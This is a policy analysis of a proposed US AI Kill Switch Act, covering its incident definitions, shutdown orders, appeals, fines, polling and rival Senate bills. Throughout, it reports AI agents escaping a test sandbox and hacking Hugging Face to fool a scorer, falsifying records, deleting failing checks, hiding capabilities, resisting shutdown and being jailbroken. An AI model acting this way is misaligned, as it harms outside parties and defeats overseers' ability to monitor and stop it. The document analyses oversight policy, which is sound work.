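The bill has no fallback if CISA misses the deadline. Supporters could sue to make the agency act, but the law would not require any company to maintain a shutdown capability or report an incident until CISA finished the rule.

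## The bill's text: when the government could order a shutdown

DHS could order a shutdown even if CISA missed every rulemaking deadline, but only after a "covered incident". The U.S. House of Representatives draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology;
- conduct by the technology that a developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
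- concealment by the technology of one of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming "or other structured testing". The same list determines what companies would have to report.

### What the four definitions cover

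The clause on shutdown instructions applies no matter who interferes, so it would cover an employee or hacker who disabled a model's off switch as well as a model that disabled its own. If a company refused a DHS shutdown order, the refusal might count as a new incident. The testing exclusion would leave out the experiments in which models have resisted shutdown.

Only the clause on deaths and damage requires actual harm. Its thresholds are about a fifth of the deaths and a tenth of the damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't specify whether to add separate losses together. If a faulty agent cost 50,000 businesses $2,000 each, the total would be $100 million, but a company could argue that these were 50,000 small incidents. Some harms also take a long time to count. A trading agent could lose $100 million in minutes, but investigators might need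 months to connect ten deaths to bad medical advice.

The concealment clause has no threshold. An agent that deleted the record of a failed command before a monitor could read it would meet the definition, even if the command was harmless. The clause also covers a model that hides its capabilities, for example by deliberately doing badly at a task. But developers mostly measure capabilities in tests, so the testing exclusion would remove the most likely cases.

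The bill gives four examples of a loss-of-control scenario:

- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context";
- changing operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights.

The bill introduces its examples with the word "including", so other unintended goals count too. If a programmer asks a coding agent to repair software that keeps failing its checks, the agent might delete the checks. Read literally, the bill makes this a loss-of-control scenario, because the agent pursued a goal nobody intended and wasn't being tested at the time.

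Such behaviour is common. OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models. A company that took the definition literally might have to send DHS thousands of reports about trivial events, and any of them could give the Secretary grounds for an order. A court might decide that "loss of control" must mean something more serious. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring a risk of serious harm.

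### Who would detect concealment

In *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, Yona asks how anyone would know that a model was concealing its capabilities. The bill doesn't make anyone responsible for finding out. A company has to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it but doesn't have to monitor its models, so a company that monitored its models less would have less to report.

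Even a careful company will miss some cases, because a monitor doesn't raise an alarm when a model has deceived it. To find them, the company would need other evidence, such as an alert from a second monitor, a complaint from a victim or a later review of the records. OpenAI found much of its models' cheating only after the Hugging Face attack, when it searched millions of past runs. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how well current oversight methods would work on more capable models, and how they could deteriorate.

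DHS could subpoena documents, take testimony under oath and investigate, but it would need some reason to start, which an employee could provide. Lieu's earlier AI bill includes whistleblower protections, but this one doesn't.

### From an incident to an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill doesn't set a standard of proof, and DHS wouldn't have to hear from the company first. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

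Under the bill's text, DHS could issue an order only after a covered incident had taken place, even if government testers had already found that a model could disable a power grid. Descriptions of the bill often make this power sound broader. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), DHS could order companies to shut down or slow models "that the government deems too dangerous". Lieu told CNBC that the government needs to be able to shut down a finished model that "might have" a catastrophic risk or flaw.

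DHS could still act before anyone got hurt, as soon as a deployed model hid something from a monitor or pursued an unintended goal. The past tense in "has occurred" matters most for a dangerous model that has so far done what people asked.

An order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could order any of the four actions the company must be able to take, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down. The bill says an order "may include" these actions, so the Secretary could probably order milder ones too, such as throttling. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith also describes the bill as calling for a graduated response. She points out that the government, not the company, would decide when and how to use it.

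The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing an emergency order. This is odd, because the order is what would cut off a hospital or power company. A court might treat the disruption as part of proportionality, but Congress could easily add the requirement to the text.

After receiving an order, the company would have to do three further things "as soon as practicable":

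- preserve the model's weights and telemetry, meaning the records of its operation;
- notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them;
- confirm to DHS that it has carried out the order.

Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restart the model if the order turns out to be a mistake. Preserving telemetry helps only if the company has been keeping it, which the bill doesn't require. Anthropic did keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

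After the company confirms that it has complied, DHS must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Inspectors might struggle to prove that no copy was still running, since OpenAI itself needed ten days to find every version of its prototype. DHS must also report to Congress on its determination, the actions it ordered and the company involved. The bill sets no deadline for the verification or the report, and doesn't require DHS to publish either.

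### An appeal, day by day

Suppose that the bill is law and that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, DHS orders a company to stop all inference of a model. The company would face these deadlines:

- **Wednesday 3 March, 9 a.m.:** The company's 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration run out.
- **Monday 8 March:** If the company petitioned at the last moment, the Secretary's five days to decide run out. If the Secretary hasn't answered, the law treats the silence as a refusal.
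- **Friday 30 April:** The company's 60 days to seek review in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit run out.

A petition to DHS does not suspend the order, so the model would stay offline while the petition is pending. Forty-eight hours is very little time for a company that may still be trying to understand what its model did. The company would also be petitioning the same department that issued the order.

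Because the bill treats silence as a refusal, DHS can't delay a case indefinitely, but it can turn down a petition without explaining why. Courts normally judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so after an unexplained refusal, judges would have to rely on whatever DHS wrote when it issued the order. The bill doesn't require DHS to explain the order in writing either.

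The company could probably go straight to court, because the bill doesn't make a petition to DHS a condition of judicial review. The bill's rule against suspending the order applies only to the petition to DHS, so judges could use their ordinary power to suspend the order while they considered the case, although they might be reluctant to overrule officials on a question of national security. The bill doesn't give the court a deadline.

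This is still more than Anthropic had in June, when Lutnick's letter offered no hearing or appeal. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic worked with the government instead of challenging the controls in court. Companies might make the same choice under Lieu's bill, since they would probably need the government's goodwill again. But the option of going to the D.C. Circuit would give them more leverage in negotiations.

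Only the company that receives an order could use the bill's appeal process. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the loss of Fable 5, could not have used it. A customer would have to sue under general administrative law and persuade a court that it had the right to sue.

The bill sets no end date for an order. It doesn't require DHS to renew the order, review it periodically or explain what the company must do to have it lifted. Suppose the company in the example found and repaired the fault on 15 May. Both deadlines would have passed, and the company would have no formal way under the bill to ask DHS to lift the order. It could ask informally and, if DHS refused, try to sue. If orders expired after, say, 14 days unless DHS made a new finding, they would still cover the emergency, and DHS would have to justify keeping the system offline.

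### What defiance would cost

A company that defied an order for 30 days could face a fine of up to:

30 × $20 million = $600 million

For violations outside the emergency provisions, such as lacking a shutdown capability or failing to report an incident, the maximum penalty is $2 million a day. The higher rate applies to any violation of the emergency subsection, so a company that switched its model off within minutes but failed to preserve the telemetry could face it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* describes the higher rate more narrowly, as the penalty for failing to comply with a shutdown order.

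The fine would hurt smaller companies more. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, so $20 million is nearly 15 days' revenue. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so it would collect more in sales by staying online than it would owe in fines.

Before fining a company, DHS would have to give it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It would also have to weigh factors including the seriousness of the violation, the company's past violations, its efforts to comply and whether it had voluntarily disclosed the problem. The 30-day cure clause might excuse a company whose off switch turned out to be broken.

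For a very large company, a court order may be a more serious threat. DHS could ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief", which could include an injunction requiring the company to obey. A company that ignored the injunction could be held in contempt. The bill contains no criminal penalties, whereas Lutnick threatened Anthropic with them in June.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

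In announcing the bill, Lieu's office claimed that it addresses the problems caused by both of the summer's incidents, as well as future cases in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails". The bill would have required both companies to maintain an off switch, assuming they met its thresholds, but it is much less clear that DHS could have ordered either of them to use it.

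Apart from the testing exclusion, the Hugging Face attack fits the definition of a loss-of-control scenario well. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve the test's tasks, but the agents broke into another company to learn how to trick the scorer.

The other definitions fit less well. Nobody died, there is no public evidence of $100 million in damage, and published accounts describe no interference with a shutdown instruction. Concealment is arguable because agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, but they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as a "monitoring mechanism". OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. Agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. One of the worst examples METR and Redwood Research's investigators found was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

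So the answer depends largely on the testing exclusion. OpenAI could argue that it applies because the attack happened during an internal evaluation, as OpenAI said when it first disclosed its role. The agents were still working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. Even if the attack went beyond red-teaming, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or limit to a controlled environment. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* accepts this reading and concludes that the episode would fall outside the law entirely. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* suggests only that the episode may not qualify for a shutdown order.

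DHS could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they left the sandbox. Under the bill, red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment and simulate real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were real, OpenAI did not control them, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The bill also defines red-teaming as one type of structured testing, so DHS could argue that "other" structured testing must have the same basic features. The exclusion presumably exists so that companies can provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every result, which is not a reason to excuse a break-in at another company.

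OpenAI probably has the better argument about the exclusion's wording, though DHS has the better one about its purpose. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario requires the technology to pursue its unintended goal outside testing, and these agents were trying to pass a test. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to file a report. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the exclusion limits reporting as well as emergency orders, so DHS might not learn of a similar attack in time to argue that the exclusion doesn't apply.

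Congress could settle the question by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the controlled environment. The rival FRONTIER Act has a narrower exception, which applies to deception in a test designed to elicit it, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The same problem would arise with other tests that went wrong. OpenAI has disclosed that a configuration error at Irregular, an outside testing company, also let OpenAI's models reach the internet during hacking exercises, without having to break out. DHS could argue that the environment was never controlled, so the exercises weren't red-teaming as the bill defines it. OpenAI could again reply that they were still structured testing.

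The bill might have covered OpenAI's problems in May better than the attack in July. When agents first reached the internet without permission, they were in training, which is not obviously testing. An OpenAI team noticed in late May. If the reporting duty had applied and the 15 days had started on 26 May, OpenAI would have had to tell DHS by 10 June, a month before the break-in. OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not apply because training tasks are also structured tests, or because a half-trained model had not yet used $100 million worth of computing power. But an early report would probably have been more useful than an emergency order six weeks later.

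### The unreleased model

Even without the testing exclusion, DHS would have had to decide whether the bill covered the prototype, which only a small number of OpenAI's staff used and which the company had never offered to customers. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so if one passed the computing threshold, the other probably did too. But the bill is unclear on whether a company's duties extend to models it uses only internally.

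DHS could have avoided that question by relying on the actions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Sol played a small part in the attack, but one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and another copied private data into a public dataset. If the testing exclusion didn't apply, those actions would probably have qualified as a covered incident.

Relying on Sol would have made it harder to choose a proportionate response. Shutting Sol down for everyone would have cut off customers who were using a version with more safeguards, while the prototype that did most of the damage could have kept running. A better order would have required OpenAI to stop the tests and lock down the research copies of both models. The bill may allow that, because the Secretary can order the company to take "action" and the listed measures are only examples. But OpenAI could have objected that an order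 about a covered technology can't apply to a model that doesn't meet the definition.

An order would also have come too late to stop the attack, since nobody connected it to OpenAI until 20 July. DHS could still have required OpenAI to preserve the evidence, checked the shutdown independently, and set a deadline for finding the remaining versions of the prototype.

### Would the bill have covered Fable 5?

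The Fable 5 case matches the bill's criteria less closely. The list of covered incidents doesn't include a weakness in safeguards, such as the jailbreak Amazon's researchers found, or access by a foreign adversary, which Commerce feared.

According to the published accounts, Fable 5 had not interfered with a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor, and the jailbreak had not caused deaths or serious damage. On the day of the order, Anthropic said nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

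The remaining ground is loss of control. DHS could argue that Fable 5 pursued an unintended goal when it wrote code for exploiting software flaws, because Anthropic did not intend it to do that. It wouldn't necessarily matter that the researchers had asked for the code, because the definition refers to the intentions of the "developer or operator", and elsewhere the bill treats operators and users as different groups. A person typing requests into Fable 5 is probably only a user.

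But a court would probably reject DHS's argument, which would make nearly every successful jailbreak a loss-of-control scenario, including one that only got a chatbot to swear. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreak, so DHS would always have grounds to act against every company the bill covers. The bill's examples also mostly describe technology acting against the people in charge of it, but Fable 5 was following a user's instructions. According to Anthropic, those amounted to asking it to read some code and fix any flaws.

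The testing exclusion might also apply again, because the researchers were looking for flaws in the model's safeguards. If their work counted as structured testing, DHS would need evidence that somebody had used the technique outside such testing.

If criminals had used the jailbreak to cause $100 million in damage, DHS would have had a much stronger case. The damage clause covers conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend, and Anthropic did not intend its model to help criminals. But an order issued after that damage could only have limited further damage. In June officials wanted to act on a warning, which the emergency provisions don't allow.

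The sponsors could close this gap by making a serious failure of safeguards a fifth kind of covered incident, but deciding what counts as serious would be difficult. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which gets some prohibited help in specific circumstances, from a universal one, which opens up a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. It said in June that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If Congress covered only universal jailbreaks, DHS still could not have ordered Fable 5 offline on the evidence Anthropic described. Covering narrow ones too would let DHS shut down almost any frontier model.

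The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. If officials had similar fears about another model, they could again send its developer a letter restricting foreign access, and the developer could not use the appeal process in Lieu's bill.

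## July to September 2026: supporters, critics and a Senate alternative

Five advocacy groups endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act when Lieu and Moran introduced it: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The announcement from Lieu's office mistakenly prints the job title of the Future of Life Institute's spokesman, Hamza Chaudhry, in place of the institute's name. The list of supporters includes no AI company or trade association.

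The groups gave different reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made a commercial argument, comparing a shutdown capability to a car's brakes. He predicted that developers who can stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets. A bank, for example, might prefer a supplier that can halt a faulty agent in minutes. But drivers control their own brakes, while the bill would also let a cabinet secretary order a shutdown. Beall's argument supports the duty to build an off switch much better than it supports the government's power to order its use.

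Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down, and he wanted Congress to act before a crisis forced it to. California's SB 53, for one, contains no such guarantee. Chaudhry argued from national security, saying he expects frontier models to run cyberattacks at machine speed and soon to help people make chemical and biological weapons. He also cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those tests are a good reason to want an off switch, but the bill excludes testing, so DHS could not act on such results.

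Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, overstated the emergency power. He said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but under the bill DHS would have to wait until a covered incident had occurred.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a step towards dealing with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but said more work was needed. He thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. Such a system might well prevent its developer from using the switch, so the bill protects less against Leahy's main fear than against ordinary malfunctions.

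ControlAI also supplied the text for a campaign urging Americans to call their representatives. According to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require companies to submit their systems for testing before deployment, but the House draft contains no such requirement. The campaign also cites an open letter from July, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI was developing faster than people's ability to understand, oversee or control it. The signatories did not necessarily support H.R. 9917.

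### The poll behind the 86 percent

Lieu's office also claimed that 86 percent of voters support requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The figure comes from the AI Policy Institute, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. The survey ended the day before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic and six weeks before Lieu introduced the bill, so respondents were not reacting to either of the summer's incidents or to his proposal.

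In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86 percent of respondents agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," 6 percent disagreed and 9 percent weren't sure. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

The statement leaves out who would control the switch, when they could use it and what the downsides might be. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) acknowledges that the item "did not specify a mechanism". Someone who wanted companies to have an off switch and the government to stay out of it could have agreed. The result is therefore evidence of support for the bill's duty on companies, but not for the power the bill would give DHS.

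The wording probably also raised the figure. People answering surveys tend to agree with statements, especially when they hear no opposing argument. The institute gave both sides on many of its other questions but not on this one. Two questions earlier in the published order, it had told respondents that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems".

The same survey also asked about government safety testing of advanced models, in a question that included critics' warnings about government influence and slower development. Fifty-nine percent supported testing and 23 percent opposed it. The two questions concern different policies, so wording can't explain the whole 27-point gap, but the testing result is probably a better guide to how a public argument over Lieu's bill would go.

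Sampling error is a smaller problem. The institute recruited people from opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys, and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. For a simple random sample of the same size, the margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,007) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

The larger figure presumably reflects the weighting, and it matches the margin of error for a random sample of about 545 people. Sampling error couldn't plausibly turn 86 percent into a minority. A margin of error doesn't measure whether people who join survey panels think differently about technology from those who don't, but the institute says YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023.

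Agreement crossed party lines, as Lieu's office said, at 88 percent among Democrats, 86 percent among independents and 83 percent among Republicans. It was lower among voters under 35, at 74 percent.

The institute describes itself as an independent research organisation, but TIME, reporting on one of its polls in 2024, called it a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. It also appears to have close ties to Beall's group, which endorsed the bill. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, about a January 2026 survey, Beall calls the results "our polling". Lieu's office should have mentioned this when using the poll to promote the bill, though none of it makes the numbers wrong.

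Another June survey covered something closer to the government's half of the bill. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 80 percent of adults would let federal officials stop a company from releasing an AI system that turned out to be risky. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49 percent chose the government and 16 percent the companies. These results are better evidence for Lieu than the 86 percent figure. But blocking a release doesn't take away a product people already use, as a shutdown would.

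### Could a government abuse the power?

An administration could use a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's experience gives reason for concern, since the government had reportedly blacklisted it for refusing certain military work before Commerce took its models offline. Nobody has shown that the June order was also retaliation, but outsiders could not easily rule it out because Commerce had published no standard for judging the danger.

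Lieu's bill would make abuse harder than export law does, mainly because it requires an incident and lets the company appeal to a court. But the bill defines an incident so broadly that almost any large developer will have had one. A hostile Secretary could therefore choose a target first and look for grounds afterwards.

If a popular chatbot's answers about a candidate annoyed the White House in the month before an election, DHS could not cite those answers as grounds for an emergency order, but it could cite a coding agent from the same company that had deleted a failing software check that week. The company might win in court by arguing that a full shutdown was disproportionate, but the election could be over by then. The Secretary could also favour a friendly company by ignoring a similar incident, because the bill permits emergency orders but does not require them.

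Supporters can fairly reply that the government already has export controls, which are less restrained, but the bill would leave those in place and add a power that can also cut off American users. The Secretary of Homeland Security's consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence offers limited protection because all three serve the same president. A narrower definition of an incident would offer more, since DHS would have to find evidence of serious danger before it could act against anyone.

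### Hospitals, businesses and long outages

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the practical concern of how businesses would keep operating after a shutdown order. Most businesses plan for short outages. A service that is available 99.9 percent of the time is offline for less than nine hours a year. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, or 432 hours, about as much downtime as such a service would have in 49 years.

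A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records could manage without it for an afternoon, but over several weeks it would need a substitute, as would everyone else who relied on the same model. Rival companies might not have enough spare AI chips to serve them all, so a backup that worked in a test could fail in a real emergency. Customers who had paid to reserve capacity would probably do best, but small clinics probably wouldn't have reserved any.

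This is an argument for using the power sparingly, and the bill allows measures short of a shutdown, such as suspending particular accounts. A dangerous fault could also harm the same hospitals if the model stayed online. And customers can lose a model without a government order if a company goes bankrupt, retires the product or withdraws it over a fault.

Congress could reduce the damage by requiring the largest companies to arrange continued service for critical customers, perhaps on an older model. The bill mentions fallbacks but lets DHS decide whether to require them. Without such arrangements, officials might find it too disruptive to switch off a popular model, which would make the emergency power weakest against the most widely used systems.

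### Attackers and models that resist

Attackers could also use an off switch. A criminal who stole the right credentials could take a model offline and demand a ransom, and a hostile government could do the same during a crisis. Either might instead try to forge an order from DHS. Someone planning to misuse a model might want to disable the switch first so the company could not interfere. Systems of this sort are not always well protected. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

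But any company that hosts a model already has commands to stop it for repairs and updates. Under the bill, DHS would send an order, and the company's staff, not DHS, would carry it out. The extra risk should therefore be small, unless DHS used its rule to demand a direct connection or a single control for every copy of a model. Companies could require two employees to approve a shutdown, keep the controls on a separate network and confirm any order with DHS through a known contact. These precautions might delay a shutdown by a few minutes, which seems acceptable.

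DW also mentioned the concern that models may become sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. Whether they could depends partly on where the switch is. The AI Policy Institute's report describes three places to intervene: access to the specialised chips, the service through which people use the model, and the data centre's power, network connections and buildings. A model that had subverted its developer's software would still need electricity, but cutting the power works only if the company knows where every copy is running, which it may not if the model can copy itself elsewhere.

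H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to shut a model down but would not specify how. A company could rely entirely on software commands, which are the quickest method but also the easiest for a capable model to interfere with. DHS could use its rule to require at least one method that doesn't pass through any system the model can reach.

DW also pointed out that the law would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Fines make open refusal expensive, but they do less to stop a company from complying slowly or searching for remaining copies less thoroughly than it could.

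### Foreign customers and open-weight models

In July, foreign politicians were already complaining about American control over AI when Secretary of State Rubio told diplomats to deny that a kill switch existed. A week later, Lieu and Moran proposed a law with "kill switch" in its title. Even if DHS never issued an order, rival suppliers could easily use the law as a selling point.

Foreigners would fare better under the bill than they did under the June order. A full shutdown would cut off Americans too, which gives officials a strong reason to be careful, and customers abroad could at least learn from the list of covered incidents what might cause one. European governments can hardly object to the principle, because the EU has a comparable power to withdraw models from its own market. But they can object to depending on officials in Washington, who would have no duty to consult them and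 would naturally put American interests first.

Foreign customers who wanted to avoid that risk could download an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did to analyse the July attack, and no shutdown order could disable their copies.

Criminals could make the same choice, probably with less trouble than a hospital would have. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit demonstration that had prompted the action against Fable 5. An order against a closed-weight model would do little to stop an attacker who could get the same help from an open-weight one.

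Lieu's answer, in effect, is that closed-weight models are the ones that have already broken into other companies, which is a good reason to start with them. Some models can't be recalled. That doesn't justify leaving the rest without an off switch, but it does limit what a shutdown order could achieve against misuse. The bill is better suited to models that malfunction on their developers' own computers, because the developer controls the copy doing the damage.

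### What the companies asked for

The head of a major AI company could support more regulation without endorsing Lieu's bill. In June, Anthropic backed a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was fair and based on technical facts. By mid-September, one of its co-founders had suggested that an emergency off button could become mandatory, according to a headline carried in Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

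On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day, and xAI's Elon Musk also agreed, according to The Next Web's *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (2026). Sloan and Jalonick (2026) write in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that all three sought greater government oversight. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for regulation.

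A call for a slowdown is different from support for an emergency shutdown law, because a slowdown concerns how quickly companies develop new models, while H.R. 9917 would deal with existing models that cause trouble. Each company might also worry about losing ground if it slowed down alone, and a rule covering its competitors would solve that problem. An order under Lieu's bill would stop only the company that received it, so its competitors could take its customers.

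Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Seoul pledges in 2024 but criticised California's SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability. General support for oversight in September therefore did not reliably indicate how companies would respond to a particular clause or penalty.

### Washington in September

President Trump led the opposition to the executives' appeals. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", Sloan and Jalonick reported. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. House Democrats, who wanted stronger action, met privately on 15 September to discuss AI.

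The split was not entirely partisan. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Trump ally Steve Bannon were due to speak at the same AI conference in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had just opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

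Hawley already had a bipartisan bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Next Web describes it as covering national security, civil liberties and labour protections. It is probably the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Evaluation could fill a gap in Lieu's emergency power by identifying a dangerous model before an incident.

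Sanders wanted to go much further. On 23 September he unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development until the new regulator was running, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The ban would extend to systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Lieu's bill would let companies build such systems and have DHS respond if one resisted a shutdown while in use.

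Senators in both parties expected nothing to pass. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed election security and the budget among the things Congress had failed to finish and asked why anyone expected it to manage AI. They were pessimistic even though OpenAI's agents had broken into another company only two months earlier.

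### Kennedy's company-controlled switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought his AI Emergency Button Act was modest enough to pass. As he summarised it on the Senate floor on 16 September, the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The developer, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

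Kennedy's bill would therefore require companies to have a technical kill switch but would not give officials the legal power to order its use. This largely removes the risk of political abuse, but the law would work only if the company noticed a problem and was willing to stop its own product.

A duty to have an off switch would not by itself have resolved either of the summer's two incidents. Anthropic thought Fable 5 was safe enough to stay online, so officials who disagreed would still have needed export controls or some other law. OpenAI did want to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, but its main difficulties were discovering that they were responsible for the attack and finding every version of the prototype. A duty that applied only to models a company sold might not have covered the prototype.

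Commercial pressure is another weakness. A company that withdraws a popular model loses revenue immediately, while the harm it prevents might have fallen on strangers. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after receiving an alert about it, even though the test involved no customers. They might have found it harder to stop a product that millions of people were paying for.

Kennedy argued that humans must be able to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better versions of itself and could, in the worst case, escape human control. A company-controlled switch would help only if someone used it before the system reached that point. In the account of his remarks, Kennedy does not mention a duty to report warning signs, test the switch or let an inspector examine it.

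The meaning of "advanced" matters just as much. Kennedy's phrase could cover a few frontier models or many ordinary products. Anadolu Agency's Turkish report describes the requirement as applying to superintelligent models, which might not exist at first. H.R. 9917's thresholds are imperfect, but most companies can at least tell from them that the bill doesn't apply to them.

### Rand Paul objects

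Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which lets senators approve a measure quickly and without a recorded vote if none of them objects. The Senate mostly uses it for routine business and uncontroversial bills. If one senator objects, supporters have to use the ordinary process, which takes up scarce floor time and usually requires 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate.

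Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause further delay.

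Both had a point. Kennedy had apparently planned to introduce and pass the bill on the same day, leaving no time for hearings or amendments. Paul told reporters on 17 September that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry that way, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate the regulatory structure first, which seems reasonable for a rule that might apply to thousands of products.

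However, Congress had already studied AI at length. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards. Sloan and Jalonick say there was little follow-up. The House task force that Lieu co-chaired published its own recommendations the same year. A new committee would be useful if it settled a specific question, such as which systems need an off switch, but Paul's subject was far broader.

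His example about doctors is a weaker objection to Lieu's bill. A company selling prescription software would probably fall below the bill's thresholds, although it could still lose a model it relied on if DHS ordered another company to shut that model down. Paul's concern about search engines is stronger, because the bill also covers companies that operate a system incorporating a covered model, and a search engine could be such a system.

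Paul would probably like Lieu's bill even less, because it would give a cabinet secretary control of the switch. He objected to Kennedy's proposal even though Kennedy had deliberately denied the government that control. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Paul had used the same tactic in December 2024 to block a bill on drones, complaining of "unchecked government overreach". He also chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, which would be the natural place for a Senate version of H.R. 9917.

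Rand Paul blocked a shortcut for John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill, but the Senate could still take up the bill in the usual way. The headline of Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, therefore overstates what happened. Republican leaders would have to give the bill time, though, and Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" for AI regulation among his Republican colleagues.

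Kennedy already had low expectations before the attempt. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms and likely impossible during the lame duck session. Speaker Johnson gave him little reason to reconsider. On 29 September, Johnson appeared at the White House with Trump and several AI executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

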